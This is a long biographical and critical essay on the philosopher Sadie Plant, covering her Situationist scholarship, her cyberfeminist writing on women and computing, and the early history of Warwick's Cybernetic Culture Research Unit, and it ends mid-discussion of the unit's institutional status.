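# Sadie Plant: her career from Situationist scholar to Warwick cyberfeminist and independent writer

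## Who is Sadie Plant, and what did her first book say about the Situationists?

Sadie Plant, born in Birmingham in 1964, is a British writer and philosopher. Her first book was a study of the Situationist International, a group of European artists and revolutionaries active from 1957 to 1972. She then became one of the best-known theorists of women and computers in the 1990s, and the first director of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at the University of Warwick. She has worked independently since 1997 and lives in Switzerland, where Pauli (2023), in *Ein Atelier in einem riesigen Garten*, introduced her as a lecturer at Bern University of the Arts. The author pages of Tate, Faber and Monoskop, each titled *Sadie Plant*, supply most of the outline between them:

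- 1985: first degree in philosophy, University of Manchester
- 1989: doctorate in philosophy, Manchester, followed by a postdoctoral post at Queen Mary and Westfield College, London
- 1990–1995: lecturer in cultural studies, University of Birmingham
- 1992: *The Most Radical Gesture*
- 1995–1997: research fellow at Warwick and director of the CCRU
- 1997: *Zeros + Ones*, on women and computing
- 1999: *Writing on Drugs*
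- 2001: *On the Mobile*, a report on mobile phones commissioned by Motorola

Plant taught cultural studies, the academic study of everyday and popular culture, at the University of Birmingham, the field's centre in Britain. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and societies. Cyberfeminism was a 1990s movement in art and theory whose members saw computers and networks as opportunities for women. Accelerationism, a later name, is the view that people should speed up the upheavals of capitalism and technology instead of resisting them.

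### Manchester and the anarchist scene

Plant earned a first-class degree in 1985 and worked as a research assistant at Queen Mary and Westfield, according to the short biography on Jahsonic's *Sadie Plant*. Her doctoral thesis was titled *Critique and Recuperation in Twentieth Century Philosophical Discourse*, and Lê (2022) quotes from it at length in *The Most Radical Philosopher*. Her first book grew out of the thesis, according to Kunsthalle Bern's *Features with Sadie Plant (philosopher and author)* (2023).

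Sources disagree about when Plant finished her doctorate and when she began lecturing at Birmingham. In *Different for girls*, a 1997 profile for *The Independent*, Jenny Turner remembers first meeting Plant at a conference in Glasgow in 1990, when Plant was still writing her thesis. Faber, Monoskop and Lê all date the doctorate to 1989. Turner was writing seven years after the meeting, and quite possibly Plant was turning the finished thesis into a book when they met. Turner and Lê also place the Birmingham lectureship after the book came out, whereas Tate and Jahsonic have her teaching there from 1990. The mistake about the lectureship matters a little more, because one of the book's harshest critics saw it as an attempt by academics to annex the Situationists to cultural studies, and Plant was a lecturer in cultural studies when it appeared.

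Turner describes Plant as part of a mostly male intellectual and anarchist scene whose members travelled the country to odd lectures and conferences, often with her driving. To The Best Of Our Knowledge's *Sadie Plant* adds that she contributed to *Here and Now*, a Situationist-inspired magazine that ran from 1985 to 1994. So she came to the subject partly as an insider, among people who thought Situationist ideas were still usable.

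### Spectacle, recuperation, détournement, dérive

Plant summarised the Situationists' ideas in *The Situationist International*, a summer 1990 article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Marx had argued that workers under capitalism lose control of what they make and so become strangers to their own labour, a condition he called alienation. The Situationists applied this idea to shopping, leisure and the home as well. In *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967), Guy Debord, the group's leading figure, called the result the spectacle, a society in which people watch images of life that are sold to them instead of living it.

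Plant uses ordinary household goods to show how this works on a person. An advertiser sells washing powder with a picture of the person who uses it and of that person's home and relationships. The buyer can adopt or reject the picture, but acts with reference to it either way. Through the picture, the advertiser promises real involvement in life, which the buyer lacks and the powder cannot provide. The buyer therefore still wants it after the purchase, and is offered a new and improved product. For this reason, the Situationists counted anyone who had lost control over their own life as proletarian, including consumers as well as factory workers.

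Recuperation is how a society absorbs a protest against it and makes it harmless. In Plant's stronger version, institutions also turn the criticism to their own advantage. One of her examples is a bank's advertising campaign, which she mentions only in passing, but the remaining details are in her article.

In 1966, some students at Strasbourg won control of their union because its moderate members didn't bother to vote, and they spent union money on a pamphlet produced with the Situationists. *On the Poverty of Student Life* attacked the student as a passive spectator of capitalist society. The pamphlet outraged the authorities, led to a court case, and set the tone for a year of agitation in French universities. Occupations, riots and a general strike of ten million workers followed in May 1968, with the strike lasting over three weeks. Someone wrote on a Paris wall, "They're buying your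 happiness. Steal it!" The strikers eventually went back to work, but the style of the revolt stayed in circulation. Twenty years later, amid nostalgia for the anniversary, the British bank NatWest used revolutionary propaganda to advertise its services in a campaign called "Student 88". Advertisers had absorbed an attack on students as consumers without anyone needing to ban it.

The Situationists' main countermeasure was détournement, turning existing images against their purpose. For example, they gave comic strip characters revolutionary dialogue. Plant traces the technique to Dada and Surrealism, earlier avant-garde movements that wanted to dissolve the line between art and life, and especially to Marcel Duchamp, who signed a urinal and presented it as sculpture. The Situationists reasoned that dissenters could use advertisements as raw material, just as advertisers used dissent. The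 dérive, an aimless drift through a city, applied this idea to streets. Walkers followed their desires and moods through places that planners had laid out for work and traffic. The Situationists saw May 1968 as both techniques on a mass scale. Plant lists cars used as barricades, cobblestones used as weapons, and rioters dressed in costumes from the occupied Odéon theatre.

### The argument of *The Most Radical Gesture*

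*The Most Radical Gesture* (1992) takes its title from a Situationist cartoon, which Lê quotes: "authority tries to recuperate even the most radical gesture". The book follows the tradition from Dada to the French philosophers who became prominent after 1968 under the labels "poststructuralist" and "postmodern". These philosophers distrusted single truths and large accounts of history, including Marxism. Plant claims that their theories build on Situationist ideas, a debt the philosophers seldom acknowledge.

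The evidence of Situationist influence is stronger for some of these thinkers than for others. Jean-François Lyotard had belonged to the radical group Socialisme ou Barbarie in the 1950s and was active in the student movement of 1968, and Plant's 1990 article treats his "drifting" style of thought as a philosophical version of the dérive. Jean Baudrillard wrote of "hyperreality", a condition in which images no longer have any reality behind them. This is the Situationist idea of the spectacle without the reality that the Situationists had opposed to it, and Plant could cite the critic Keith Reader, who in 1987 had described Baudrillard's use of Situationist ideas as a burglary. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, like the Situationists, wrote about desire as a political force. The critic Martin McQuillan, in the British Council's *Sadie Plant*, counts them among the thinkers who rebuilt political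 theory in the light of the movement's apparent failure, but in their case the link looks more like a shared theme than traceable borrowing. Some of the similarities between all these thinkers and the Situationists may also come from common sources, such as the sociologist Henri Lefebvre, with whom Debord had studied and who was also writing about consumer society in those years.

The Situationists saw alienation as a product of capitalism, so they believed it could end. Plant argues that their postmodern successors made it permanent, because they held that language and power shape everything people call real, which leaves no unspoiled experience to recover. She thinks this gives them no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. Michel Foucault, who studied power, can describe resistance but can't say what it is for. Baudrillard ends up admiring the passivity of the masses. Near the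 end of the book, in a passage Petra Leuz reproduces in Processed World's *The Most Radical Gesture*, Plant observes that in postmodern company "talk of revolution becomes embarrassing". She wanted to restore "some sense of meaning, purpose, and passion" to the discussion, in words M. Neary quotes in Radical Chains' *Situating the Situationists*.

Postmodernists reject the question of whether criticism can escape recuperation, because an idea can only be co-opted if it was once independent of society. In their view, no idea ever was. People make every idea out of the language and values of the society they live in, so criticism was complicit from the start.

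Plant accepts the middle step but denies the conclusion. She argues that a critic doesn't need a vantage point outside society, because society itself supplies the standard. Advertisers and politicians promise freedom, choice and participation, which people want but do not get, so the critic can judge society against those promises. She also accuses the postmodernists of contradicting themselves, because saying that no reality lies behind the images is itself a claim about how things really are. In the thesis, as Lê quotes it, she holds that criticism depends on there being a reality, "whether or not it is accessible".

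The charge of contradiction seems right, but it proves less than Plant needs. It shows that Baudrillard can't state his position consistently. It doesn't give critics access to the reality against which they are supposed to judge the spectacle, and a standard they can't reach is not much use to them. The argument from broken promises is better because it doesn't require that access. Its weakness is that, on Plant's own account, disappointed customers mostly buy something else.

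In the 1990 article, Plant argues that advertisers and institutions can always recuperate criticism, that critics can then subvert the commodified version and take it back, and that this process never ends. She conceded that the exhibition of Situationist art at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts was a case of recuperation and that her own article might be another. She thought what mattered was that people who discussed the theory went on practising it. In a review from the same year, quoted in Ediciones Holobionte's *Sadie Plant's speculative turn*, she granted that nothing escapes capitalism but still preferred "the loud and active search for possibilities" to silence. Late in the book she writes of a continuing "search for irrecuperable forms of expression and communication". Lê reads her later writing on women and machines as a continuation of that search.

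### Reviews, and the claim that it became the standard work

The most widely read review was probably Greil Marcus's, in the London Review of Books in 1993. Marcus had written about the Situationists himself in *Lipstick Traces* (1989), a history running from Dada to punk. He called Plant's book "a precise explication" and rated it far above two French histories, by Jean-François Martos and Pascal Dumontier, that Debord's own publisher had issued. But he complained that it was "disembodied", and that a reader would hardly guess that particular people, capable of loyalty and betrayal, had written the texts. The criticism is fair, because the book treats a small, quarrelsome group that kept expelling its members chiefly as a source of arguments.

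Leuz was warmer, and recommended the book as clear, useful and fun. *Processed World*, a radical magazine about office work, was not quite a disinterested judge, since Plant mentions it as an advocate of workplace rebellion such as phoning in sick. The bookseller's listing for Plant's book quotes an academic journal, *Modern & Contemporary France*, calling it "timely and important". Publishers choose such quotations, so this one carries little weight.

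The serious objections came from the Marxist left. Neary, who counted their own political milieu among those the Situationists had inspired, began by applying Plant's central concept, recuperation, to her own book. Neary called it the academic establishment's fullest attempt yet to recuperate the movement and use it to revive a dying postmodernism, but also considered it important for anyone interested in the subject and praised its account of Debord. Plant had anticipated the charge of recuperation, as her remark about her own article shows. The charge is only half fair, since she spends much of her effort attacking the postmodernists she is supposed to be reviving.

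Neary's second and more fundamental objection is that Debord misread Marx, blaming alienation on the division of labour and on commodities when its source is wage labour. An employer who has bought a day of someone's capacity to work will try to get as much out of it as possible, the worker will resist, and the contract entitles both to do so. This conflict is inherent in production and recurs every day. Debord's theory has no equivalent, and Plant repeats it uncritically, so she reduces the basic conflict of capitalism to dissatisfaction with what is on sale, the gap between "life as it is and life as it could be". She can explain why people are unhappy, but not which people would revolt or what would drive them to it. This is the main weakness of the argument from broken promises. Plant could have cited May 1968, when ten million people stopped work and, by her account, pay was not their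 main concern. But one month in one country is weak evidence for a general theory, and the strikers went back to work after a large pay rise.

Turner wrote in 1997 that the book had "become the standard work in its field". The publisher billed it as the first major study of the Situationists, but it could only have been the first in English, since Plant herself had called Martos's French history thorough in a 1990 footnote. Turner's claim is more defensible. Monoskop lists an Arabic translation, published in Cairo in 1999, and a Spanish one from 2008, and Routledge put out an e-book of *The most radical gesture* in 2002, which is wide circulation for an academic's first book. But Turner was an acquaintance writing a friendly profile, and gave no evidence. Other books have also appeared since, including *The Situationists and the City* in 2009, McKenzie Wark's *The Spectacle of Disintegration*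 in 2013, and a critical handbook to the movement, discussed in Protean's *Speak of Revolution* (2021). Turner's description is reasonable for English readers in the 1990s who wanted the theory explained in one volume, since Plant's book was a natural place for them to start, but it is too strong for the subject as a whole today.

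## How did she come to write about women, computers and machine intelligence?

Plant turned to computers while she was teaching cultural studies at Birmingham. In the 1970s Stuart Hall, Dick Hebdige and Paul Willis had worked in her department, then called the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies, where they treated the styles and rituals of youth subcultures as forms of resistance. The music journalist Simon Reynolds (1999), in *Renegade Academia*, writes that this spirit was long gone when Plant arrived. She did like the students, who shared her enthusiasm for raves and digital technology.

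Plant happened to be in the department when the university computerised it in about 1992. In *IT girl for the 21st century*, an interview with Ann Treneman for *The Independent* (1997), she said that people at the time thought the Net was inherently male, a place for "a boy nerd". She found this ridiculous and set out only to disprove it. She came across Ada Lovelace "quite by accident" in the process. Lovelace, a Victorian mathematician, became the heroine of Plant's second book.

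### "Cyberpositive"

Around the same time, Plant wrote the essay "Cyberpositive" with Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer at Warwick. They first presented it in 1992 at Pharmakon, a symposium on drug culture. According to Monoskop, it appeared in print in 1994 in *Unnatural*, an anthology edited by the media theorist Matthew Fuller.

The title plays on two terms from cybernetics. In negative feedback, a system corrects its own deviations. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it has warmed up, so the temperature stays near the setting. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. A bank run can make even a sound bank collapse this way. When a few depositors fear that the bank will fail and withdraw their money, it has less cash, which gives the other depositors a better reason to panic and withdraw theirs.

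Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, favoured negative feedback because it keeps systems stable. Reynolds explains that Plant and Land took the opposite side. They thought that markets, like the depositors, tend towards runaway feedback, that this breaks up the structures institutions use to keep control, and that people should welcome it. They called capitalism "a viral contagion" and declared that "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind". Mackay and Avanessian's *Introduction* to their anthology of accelerationist writing quotes the essay's best-known lines: "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." In other words, people living through an upheaval see their old arrangements failing and mistake the arrival of new ones for a disaster.

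Plant and Land are right that runaway processes can destroy controls, but it doesn't follow that there will be less control afterwards. After the bank runs of the early 1930s, the American government insured deposits and supervised banks more closely.

Plant later gave Reynolds a calmer explanation. She said left-wing criticism could easily continue but would never achieve anything, so any departure from the global consensus had to come from elsewhere. She found one in passages where Deleuze and Guattari suggest speeding capitalism up instead of slowing it down. Marx, too, had written of capitalism sweeping away the past, and she responded, "Maybe it should sweep away faster".

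She also distinguished markets from capitalism, taking from the historian Fernand Braudel the idea that what people call capitalism mixes two opposed things, free exchange and control by states and corporations. When Fuller asked her about the difference in a mid-1990s interview, *Intelligence Is No Longer on the Side of Power*, she gave Mexico as an example of a market. People there traded everything for a few cents, she said, even through years of central planning, and the circulation gave everyone a chance to "crawl off the ground". She thought that markets were now eroding the states and corporations they had once served, and cited IBM as a giant that its own market had overtaken. She wanted "a real anarchism that actually would destroy the state", and thought the welfare state was already over. This position is more attractive than the essay's, but it depends on small traders staying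 free of large ones, and she gave no reason why a successful trader wouldn't grow into a corporation like IBM.

Reynolds contrasts Plant with Land on this point, calling her attitude "more humanely ambivalent". Land described capitalism as "an invasion from the future", a virus that an artificial intelligence sets off in the past to bring about its own construction. Plant had supported the miners in their strike of the mid-1980s, but by the late 1990s she saw the Conservatives' privatisations and welfare cuts as "a revolution", and credited the end of "the dependency culture" with helping to cause the decade's boom in British pop, fashion and art. She granted that this was painful for communities that ended up "on the scrapheap of history", but compared them to species that flourish and die. Her tone is kinder than Land's, but her conclusion about such communities is arguably not much different.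 They differed more clearly in what they liked about markets. Ediciones Holobionte, which publishes her collected essays in Spanish, stresses her preference for the bazaar, do-it-yourself culture and other things built from the bottom up.

### From the essays to *Zeros + Ones*

Plant brought women into her argument in 1993 with "Beyond the Screens", an essay for the magazine *Variant*. Lê quotes her statement there that "Humanity is living out the last days of the spectacle". Plant called the process that was ending the spectacle cyberfeminism. Her first book had dealt with people who criticised the spectacle, but she now expected machines to end it.

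Plant explained the connection between women and machines most fully in *The Future Looms* (1995). The paper started from the French philosopher Luce Irigaray's argument that Western men had cast themselves as the people who act and know, and had used women as mirrors, servants and go-betweens. In this account, women got by through mimicry, playing whatever part men required. Plant thought this also described computers, which can imitate a typewriter, a calculator or any other machine. She added that a good enough mimic goes beyond what it copies. A computer that passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would, she reasoned, already be more than a human intelligence. She concluded that women and software, both developed to serve men, were "poised to betray" them.

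*On the Matrix* (1996) went further, defining cyberfeminism as a revolt by "the goods and materials of the patriarchal world" (quoted in Susanna Paasonen's *Digital, Human, Animal, Plant*, 1998). "Matrix" is Latin for womb and was also the novelist William Gibson's word for cyberspace. But Plant's link between women and computers was still only an analogy, since both could be good at imitation without sharing a fate. In *Zeros + Ones* (1997), she tried to show that they also shared a history.

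Plant's history of women and computing begins with textiles, which in most societies were women's work. A woven pattern comes from the order in which the threads cross, rather than being added on top like paint on a canvas, so the finished cloth also records how the weaver made it. Plant treats this as an early way of storing information. Weaving could require a lot of information. Ancient Chinese patterns required weavers to lift about 1,500 threads in various combinations, and before the 18th century, setting up a loom for a single design could take two or three weeks.

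In the early 1800s the French engineer Joseph Marie Jacquard strung punched cards together to automate the selection of threads on a loom. The holes in each card determined which groups of threads the loom raised, and a new chain of cards gave a new pattern. One silk portrait of Jacquard took 24,000 cards and was so fine that two members of the Royal Academy mistook it for an engraving. Plant describes this automation as a "migration of control" from the weaver to the machine, a phrase she borrows from the theorist Manuel De Landa.

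**The two engines.** The English engineer Charles Babbage, who owned a copy of that portrait, designed two quite different machines. The Difference Engine, part of which he put on show in 1833, calculated tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and those gaps always grow by 2. So the machine could add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get 25. The Analytical Engine was a design for a general-purpose machine. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" to work on them, terms Babbage took from the textile industry, and it took its instructions from Jacquard's cards. It could repeat a group of cards as often as a calculation needed, and compare two numbers to choose its next step. The Irish Times' *A loom with a view*, a 1997 interview with Plant, says that the loom inspired the Difference Engine and calls that the first computer. Both statements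 fit the Analytical Engine instead, which Babbage never built.

**Lovelace's notes.** Ada Lovelace translated an 1842 paper on the Analytical Engine by the Italian engineer Louis Menabrea and added notes three times as long as the paper. She wrote that the engine "weaves Algebraical patterns, just as the Jacquard loom weaves flowers and leaves". Plant calls the notes the first example of computer programming. People usually call Lovelace the first programmer because of one calculation in them, of the Bernoulli numbers. In a recollection that Plant includes, Babbage said he had worked out the algebra for it to save Lovelace the trouble, and that she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake", so the calculation looks like joint work.

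The bigger gap in Plant's history is between the 1840s and the 1940s. Plant admits that even sympathetic historians think Lovelace had no influence on modern computers. She answers that influence isn't always direct, and her best example is the screw. Babbage's demands for precision lay behind Joseph Whitworth's 1841 proposal for standard screw threads, which all later engineering needed. That influence was real, but it came from Babbage's workshop, not Lovelace's programs. The evidence linking the loom to the Analytical Engine is solid, but the evidence linking the Engine to the modern computer is much weaker.

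Plant has better evidence for the 20th century. Women typed, ran switchboards, kept accounts and did calculations, and "computer" was a job title before it meant a machine. Grace Hopper programmed the American Mark 1 in the 1940s, and women later assembled silicon chips. Employers gave women this work because they considered it minor. As a result, Plant argues, women were already working with the new technology when it became important.

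In the last step, Plant argues that women and machines escape control together. Automation and the decline of heavy industry had made physical strength less valuable, and employers now wanted people who could adapt and change jobs, as women had long had to do. By 1994 women made up nearly a quarter of Britain's self-employed, twice as many as in 1980. The Net, which began in 1969 as an American military project, had grown without a central hub or anyone in command. In both cases, people had designed a system to preserve the existing order, but it had produced a different result.

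The title of *Zeros + Ones* refers to the digits of computer code, which Plant reads as the old picture of the sexes, in which man is one and woman is nothing. She points out that a hole in a punched card counts as one and a blank as zero, so the supposed absence carries the signal. The reversal is clever, though a designer could assign the digits the other way round.

Plant still had in mind recuperation, the problem from her Situationist book. She writes that large corporations were flattening their own hierarchies to get self-organising activity "on their side", and that such networks fall back into ordinary organisation as soon as they have organised themselves. This counts against the hope that machines had solved the problem.

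### Serial machines and learning machines

Plant based her views on machine intelligence on a contrast between top-down and bottom-up computing. She told Fuller that the first computers were serial, carrying out one instruction after another through a central processor. She called them top-down systems that tended to perpetuate a top-down world. Early artificial intelligence worked similarly, with experts writing rules for the machine to follow. Researchers were now building systems that learned from the bottom up. For Plant, the point about an intelligent machine was that "it will learn its own stuff" and not necessarily what the experts feed into it.

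In a neural network, the main example of this approach, many simple units pass signals to one another. Training strengthens or weakens the connections until the network gives good answers, so nobody has to write the rules. In the printed version of "The Future Looms", as quoted by Lê, Plant wrote that machine intelligence "learns to organize, and learn, for itself".

By 1997 she was predicting that every computer would become like a small version of the Net. She told Treneman that serial logic followed "a male model of thinking", while future computers would work more like what 19th-century doctors called hysteria, a diagnosis they gave mostly to women. They would "jump around", and when one part broke down, everything would flip to another part.

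She was right about learning, as Lê points out, since neural networks went on to beat people at chess and Go and to take over tasks such as translation and face recognition. But her political prediction doesn't follow from the technical one. A network with no centre can still have one owner, who decides what it learns and who may use it. Plant anticipated the question of ownership. She told Fuller that she didn't much mind other people making money from the technology but did mind them controlling it, and she doubted that profit and control still went together.

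### A word she used and then refused

The publisher's press release for *Zeros + Ones* called Plant a "self-proclaimed cyberfeminist". She told Treneman that it "was never a word that I volunteered or called myself", and that she would rather just be a writer. Her denial is hard to reconcile with the full titles of "Beyond the Screens" and "On the Matrix", which both contain the word. Yvonne Volkart also writes in *La fantasía ciberfeminista sobre el placer del cyborg* that Plant claimed to have coined it, at about the same time as the Australian artists VNS Matrix used it in their 1991 manifesto.

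Most of this can be reconciled. In 1993 Plant used "cyberfeminism" for something that was happening, which had "neither theory nor practice, no goals and no principles". Nobody can be a member of a process like that, so she could name cyberfeminism without calling herself a cyberfeminist, although she plainly did volunteer the word.

### If nobody makes it happen

Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history who argued with Plant and Land in public several times, accused their circle of "inevitabilism". She told Reynolds that exciting talk about flows of capital "absolve[s] one from morality" because it leaves out people's decisions, and that "human will is not nothing".

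Reynolds sets a passage from *Zeros + Ones* against this. Plant writes there that nothing takes "the credit—or the blame" for the changes. She accepts that political struggles have played a part, but thinks cultures are too complex for anyone to attribute the outcome to them. She also denies in the book that she is a technological determinist, since people usually introduce machines to keep things as they are. So she has an answer to the charge that technology causes everything, but a weaker one to Williamson's complaint that she gives people nothing to do. In the interview with Fuller, Plant said that people shouldn't want to take political control and recommended "a bit of tinkering here and there". Her example of change without politics was that girls had begun to do better at school behind the backs of the equal opportunities lobby. She offered no evidence that the lobby had made no difference.

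Plant's own figures suggest that political decisions mattered. *Zeros + Ones* records that American women earned 75 cents for every dollar earned by men in 1992, that Britain had only sixty women MPs, and that scarce childcare and the benefits system kept many British women out of work. Governments and parties can choose to change all of these. Plant also told The Irish Times that she was "pushing the chaotic side, partly in fear of the controlling forces taking over", which implies that the outcome could depend on who pushed and so wasn't automatic.

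Paasonen, a Finnish writer and artist, made the most detailed feminist criticism of Plant. She asked whether uncertain and often badly paid work was a future to celebrate, and who would profit from it. Lê replies that Plant was only describing such work. This is partly true, since Plant mentions women stuck with the insecure jobs that men had rejected. But Plant also calls women "advanced players" of the new economic game, which sounds like praise.

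Paasonen also objected to how Plant writes about women. Irigaray's "woman" is a figure from philosophy books, which Irigaray exaggerates to expose the men who wrote them. Plant treats this figure as a fact about real women, and supports it with medical claims about touch and an *Economist* article on men's and women's brains. Paasonen thinks this revives the old belief that women have a fixed nature, which is now said to suit computers. Plant could point to "The Future Looms", where she says that her feminism doesn't look for a female identity. But a history that runs from Neolithic weavers to programmers needs something to connect them, and if it isn't women's nature, it has to be the jobs that men left to women. That argument is much easier to defend, and the book would be stronger if Plant had kept to it.

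Another criticism, from Paasonen, is that the book tells a white, Western tale. This is a little unfair, because although the main characters are mostly European, the book also describes businesswomen in China, Thailand and Indonesia and credits Indian and Arab mathematicians with the digits in its title. Her criticism about access is stronger. When the magazine *Geekgirl* asked Plant about women in poorer countries, Plant replied that "soon the issue will not be of access but how to avoid it". Paasonen answered that many people in such countries still had no telephone.

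Reviewers also complained about the book's form. It has dozens of short chapters, no proper introduction, and quotations whose sources appear only in the notes at the back. *The Irish Times* called it "a segmented ramble", and Treneman advised readers to take it like poetry. Plant wrote it this way because she thought that reality doesn't run along "the neat straight lines of the printed page", and she admired Lovelace for putting her best work in notes to someone else's text. She also told *The Irish Times* that she wasn't adding women to the standard male story, but trying to complicate the idea of what that history is. These reasons justify the jumps between subjects, but not the missing evidence. Paasonen pointed out that Plant gave no source for her claim that half of the Net's users were women, which most surveys contradicted.

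Other attacks were ruder. Lê lists an article called "Cyberdrivel" in *Here and Now*, the magazine Plant had contributed to, and one called "A World of Cybertwits" in the *Financial Times*. At the first international cyberfeminist conference, in 1997, the artist Cornelia Sollfrank thanked Plant and VNS Matrix for the term and said she would have to neglect what they meant by it.

Lê thinks that these critics missed the point by looking for a programme to liberate women. On this reading, autonomous machines are at the centre of Plant's feminism. They have the qualities that men had assigned to women, such as fluid identity and a lack of reason, and they are escaping all human control, including women's. Lê calls the result "a feminism without women", and Plant's own remark that hers "may not be a feminism at all" supports this. The interpretation explains why she went from the Situationists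 to computers, and it fits the essays of 1993 very well. It fits *Zeros + Ones* less well, because Plant spends many pages there on women's wages, businesses and exam results, which would be strange if she cared only about the machines.

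## What did she build at Warwick, and why did she leave?

In 1995 Plant was predicting the end of universities while working at one. She told Turner that it was irrelevant whether she was arguing herself out of a job, "if universities are going the way I think they're going". Shortly afterwards Warwick gave her a six-year senior fellowship. A Times Higher Education diarist noted with amusement that Plant, one of the first recruits to Warwick's research fellowships, had announced in the then-current issue of *Wired* that new technology was about to make universities redundant. She conceded that the present system might last a while, but said that "intelligence is already trafficked elsewhere".

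According to Reynolds, Plant was about to leave academia when the fellowship came up. Warwick also offered the prospect of her own research centre, and she decided to give universities one last try.

### Virtual Futures

Plant already knew the people she was joining. In May 1994 a group of Warwick postgraduates had launched Virtual Futures, a conference on philosophy and technology. Dan O'Hara, an organiser, recalls on the Virtual Futures website that about 300 people came and a club night kept the event solvent. Plant gave one of the main talks, "Coming Across the Future". Nick Land closed the weekend with "Meltdown", a vision of markets and machine intelligence dissolving human society.

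*Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994* (1994), written by another speaker, records the argument that followed about deterritorialization, Deleuze and Guattari's word for the breaking loose of people, money or ideas from whatever holds them in place. Land wanted no limit to it. Manuel De Landa answered that Deleuze and Guattari had become more careful by the time they wrote *A Thousand Plateaus*, because structures that people tear down too fast can come back harder than before. When someone asked Land for an example of a tool the others could use, he "fell (dramatically) silent". De Landa's objection also applies to "Cyberpositive", the essay Land had written with Plant.

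Stivale also noticed people at Warwick who were openly hostile to the event. The quarrel over whether this was philosophy had started before Plant worked there.

The 1995 conference drew 540 people, nearly twice as many as the year before, according to Durham (1995) in *Cyber seers*. The organisers later gave higher figures, claiming over 800 on the Virtual Futures site, and O'Hara recalled in 2007 that almost a thousand attended a single session. Durham's figure is safer, since it was published within weeks of the conference and is consistent with O'Hara's own figure of 300 for the first year. A weekend ticket cost £30, and registrations brought in nine-tenths of the income. The organisers had written to about fifty companies for support, and only book publishers replied.

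VNS Matrix's *virtual futures 1995* lists Plant as chair of a panel on the future of cyberfeminism. At the same event, the Australian artist Stelarc let a machine jerk his left arm about with 50-volt shocks. Durham found that a new faction had replaced the followers of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida as the department's radicals, and called its members "cybernetic materialists". Eric Cassidy, one of the organisers, said this meant "Nick Land, Sadie Plant and 70 per cent of the graduate school", although Plant was still employed at Birmingham.

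### The first year

Plant moved to Warwick that autumn and brought a number of her students with her. The members date the CCRU from October 1995 in Ccru's *Communique One* (1998). Robin Mackay, then a philosophy student at Warwick, described the newcomers in an interview with Christopher Haworth, *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle*. Several belonged to a group called Switch, which included Mark Fisher, later a well-known cultural critic. They gave joint papers against a backdrop of clips from *Terminator* and *Predator*. (Mackay puts Plant's arrival in 1996 but warns that the memory may be faulty, and Durham had already reported in June 1995 that she would start that autumn.)

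The students had their own reasons for leaving Birmingham. In *93–97 Rewind* (2021), a talk published on readthis.wtf, Mackay explains that cultural studies interpreted a subculture through the meanings its members attached to it, and that Plant and her students could see how badly this worked for raves. In *Communique Two* (2001), Ccru members wrote that many of them "had fled cultural studies", disgusted by academics who claimed to speak for the oppressed.

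"Cybernetic culture" in the unit's name meant both culture made with computers and culture treated as a feedback system. The group's favourite example was jungle, a fast British dance music built from chopped-up drum samples. Producers made tracks in their bedrooms, pirate radio stations broadcast them, and clubs tested them at full volume. Other producers then took apart whatever had worked and built new tracks from it, without anyone planning the result. According to Reynolds, Warwick had expected something closer to Internet studies.

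In the first year, the members ran reading groups, lecture series and sessions where they shared their research. At the Afro-Futures seminar in February 1996, they and the music writer Kodwo Eshun explored the links between theory, rhythm and jungle. Mackay had started the magazine *Collapse* with another student, Robert O'Toole, before Plant arrived, although Reynolds also lists it among the unit's activities. Mackay ran off copies by taking the department's photocopying card.

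The CCRU's text "Swarmachines" began when Plant was invited to talk about Situationism at the Haçienda, a Manchester nightclub. The group cut up everyone's contributions and taped them together on the floor of Fisher's flat in Birmingham, then recorded the voices over a jungle soundtrack and took a cassette to Manchester. Mackay dates this to January 1996, though Ccru's *Resume* puts it in the autumn. The printed text, on Ccru's *1 swarm*, dismisses the Situationists' habit of expelling people as "a spectacular distraction". Reynolds notes that it ends with the boast "alienated and loving it". Plant had defended the Situationists in her first book because they believed alienation could end. The piece was collective, so the line may not be hers, but the people around her had clearly given up that hope.

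The year's work led up to Virtual Futures 96 in May. The original organisers had left Warwick, and O'Hara writes that the conference continued under Plant. The CCRU advertised it as "an antidisciplinary event" and mixed DJ sets with talks by De Landa, the novelist Pat Cadigan and others. Mackay, who helped organise it, remembers a split during the planning. Some wanted technical discussion of complex systems and biotechnology, while Fisher and the CCRU wanted performances that combined theory, video and music. The CCRU largely got its way, and some regulars complained that nobody was talking about cyberspace any more. The organisers also mismanaged the money. Mackay thinks this got the philosophy department into trouble and was why there was no conference the next year.

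### Whose unit was it?

Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that the unit was originally for Plant, and that it grew around her interests and the postgraduates she had brought from Birmingham. Land is often described as an equal founder. A conference biography on Incredible Machines calls him "faculty co-founder, along with Sadie Plant", and Treneman's 1997 interview likewise describes Plant as having helped to found it. O’Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, agrees with Benjamin that Plant set it up, and says Land led it only after she left.

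The CCRU's own version is stranger. Reynolds quotes a message in which the unit "uses Sadie Plant as a screen and Warwick University as a temporary habitat". The shorter version of the article, in *Simon’s interview with CCRU* (Reynolds, 2005), dates that message to November 1997. Plant's name no longer appears in the text on the group's website, dated 1998. Land's name is missing too, and the members declare there that the CCRU has no "biographical attribution", so the omission reflects a principled objection to founders rather than a snub to Plant.

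Benjamin's account fits the formal facts best. The fellowship and the promised centre were Plant's, and Mackay remembers that she got the group a room. Benjamin also had little reason to flatter her, having admitted to "mixed feelings about what Sadie and Nick do". But Land had taught at Warwick since 1987, and a circle of students, including Mackay, had gathered around his courses well before Plant came. Plant and Land were therefore not co-founders on paper, but the term roughly fits how the group formed.

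### An office without a unit

Plant's fellowship was in the social sciences, but the CCRU was initially attached to philosophy because she worked on philosophers such as Deleuze and Guattari. The plan was to make it independent. Benjamin told Reynolds that a proposed research centre goes through various committees, with an external committee overseeing its standards, and exists once the university approves it. Approval would have let the postgraduates register with the CCRU instead of with philosophy.

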